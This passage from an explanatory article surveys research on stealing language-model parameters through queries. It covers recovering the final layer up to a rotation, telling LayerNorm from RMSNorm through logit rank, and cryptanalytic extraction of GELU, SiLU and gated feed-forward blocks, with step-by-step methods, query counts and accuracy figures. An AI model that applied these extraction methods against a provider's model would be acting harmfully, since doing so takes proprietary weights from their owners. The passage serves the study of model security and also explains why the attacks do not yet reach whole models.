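The unknown matrix $G^{\top}G$ is symmetric, so it has $h(h+1)/2$ independent entries, and the equation is linear in them. In the width-two example, three suitable answers would be enough. These answers determine $G$ up to a rotation, and Carlini, Paleka and colleagues prove that no attacker can determine the rotation by querying.

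Because of the fixed length, the logits lie on an ellipse, or its equivalent in higher dimensions. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) proposes using this ellipse to identify a model, because it is so hard to find. The number of queries grows roughly with $h^3$ and the computing time with $h^6$. At a width of 4,096, the linear system has about 8.4 million unknowns, and collecting the logits for it four at a time would take more than 8 billion queries. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) points out that the queries and computing time still grow only polynomially, so the protection is practical and not cryptographic.

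The logits can also show whether a model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the hidden state's entries before scaling, which removes one dimension, while RMSNorm only scales. The learned bias that usually follows LayerNorm adds a dimension back, but subtracting the average logit vector from every logit vector removes the bias, and the rank then falls by one. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues saw this drop in the data from ada and babbage.

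*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) cautions that the rank can overstate how much information the hidden state carries. If a model passes its hidden state through a narrow nonlinear layer, the logits can span many directions while depending on only a few variables.

### Feed-forward blocks

Before the last layer, a language model repeats two kinds of block many times. Attention blocks combine information from different tokens, and feed-forward blocks process each token's vector separately. A feed-forward block is a small MLP, so two papers from 2026 examined whether an attacker who could query one on its own could recover its parameters.

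*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, by Hasan and Vassilev, covers ordinary blocks with GELU or SiLU activations. Like the 2019 method of Fornasier and colleagues, its attack recovers the neurons' weight directions from matrices of second derivatives. Every query returns all the block's outputs, so one set of 8,193 queries around a single input gives the second derivatives of all 64 outputs. The attacker combines these into 16 matrices and searches for one set of 128 weight directions that explains them all.

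Four matrices are too few to determine the directions, because they contain only 8,320 independent numbers and there are 8,576 unknowns. With four, the search still fitted the data closely, but it found none of the directions to within the paper's threshold. With eight it found some, and with 16 it found most.

The targets were small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The recovered directions had an average cosine similarity with the true ones of 0.919 for GELU and 0.940 for SiLU, where 1 is a perfect match. A cosine of 0.919 is an angle of about 23 degrees, so the recovery was far from exact. Hasan and Vassilev then fixed the directions, fitted the block's other parameters to 12,000 more answers, and put the copy back into the otherwise unchanged classifier. The resulting classifier's predictions matched the original's on 92.8% of test images for GELU and 95.0% for SiLU.

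Many current language models use gated blocks instead, which multiply two signals together. Each hidden unit contributes

$$ \text{(output weights)} \times \sigma(w_g \cdot x)\,(w_u \cdot x), $$

where $\sigma$ here stands for SiLU or GELU, $w_g$ holds the gate weights and $w_u$ the value weights. The product adds terms to the second derivatives that mix the two sets of weights. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, separate them by comparing the answers at $x$ and $-x$.

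Take a block with one input and one hidden unit, $f(x) = 3x \cdot \mathrm{SiLU}(2x)$. It returns 5.285 at $x = 1$ and 0.715 at $x = -1$, so the sum is 6 and the difference is 4.570. If the gate weight were −2, the outputs would be −0.715 and −5.285, so the difference would still be 4.570 but the sum would be −6. The difference depends on the size of the gate weight but not on its sign, which can be recovered from the sum.

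For a full block, the attack has three main steps:

1. Search the second derivatives for the directions of the gate weights.
2. Fit the differences at small and large inputs to find the gate weights' sizes, together with the value and output weights. For small inputs the difference grows with the square of the gate weight, and for large ones in proportion to it, which separates the gate weight from the others.
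3. Solve for all the signs together, because the sums are linear in them.

This makes signs much easier to find than in a deep ReLU network. In tests on six layers of Qwen3-0.6B, an open language model, every sign was correct. The copies covered all 1,024 inputs and 128 of the 1,024 outputs, with median relative errors between $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $9 \times 10^{-6}$. The full procedure took about 28.5 million queries for three of the layers, or roughly four per recovered weight. A copy of a block from Gemma-3-1B covered all inputs and outputs, with a median error of 0.5%.

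Those targets ran in 64-bit arithmetic. When Shi and Fu ran a Qwen block in its usual 16-bit format and attacked it through 192 of its inputs, the median error rose to 4.6%. Only about 2% of the recovered weights matched the stored values exactly, and the attack missed some gate directions almost completely.

### Why a block is not a model

Both attacks assume the attacker can send any vector directly into a block and read the vector that comes out. This could happen if a company split a model across several machines and exposed the connection between them. An ordinary customer sends text and sees, at most, some probabilities for the next token.

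Estimating a derivative requires tiny changes to the input, but an attacker can only replace one token with another. The vector that reaches the block also depends on the earlier layers, and the attacker doesn't know how to make them produce $x$, let alone $-x$ or a slightly shifted copy. Normalisation before the block fixes the vector's length, so the attacker couldn't compare small inputs with large ones as Shi and Fu do.

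The block's output is hidden too. The model adds it to the block's input, and later blocks transform the sum before it reaches the last layer. Attention makes this harder to undo because it mixes the vectors of different tokens in proportions that depend on the tokens. Shi and Fu say that handling attention and the surrounding layers from the final outputs alone remains unsolved.

Recovering the last layer lets the attacker compute the final hidden state for any prompt, up to the unknown matrix $G$. But the rank argument doesn't work on the earlier blocks, because it needs a layer that is linear in its inputs, and those blocks are not. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack by even one layer.

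The size and low precision of language models add to the difficulty. Errors grew from layer to layer even in small ReLU networks queried in 64-bit arithmetic, and language models have many more layers and often run in 16 bits or fewer. But low precision might also help an attacker. If a provider stores each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, very few choices of $G$ would turn $\tilde W$ into a matrix of permitted values, so the attacker could in principle identify the true $W$. Finding $W$ this way is NP-hard in general, though particular cases may be easier.
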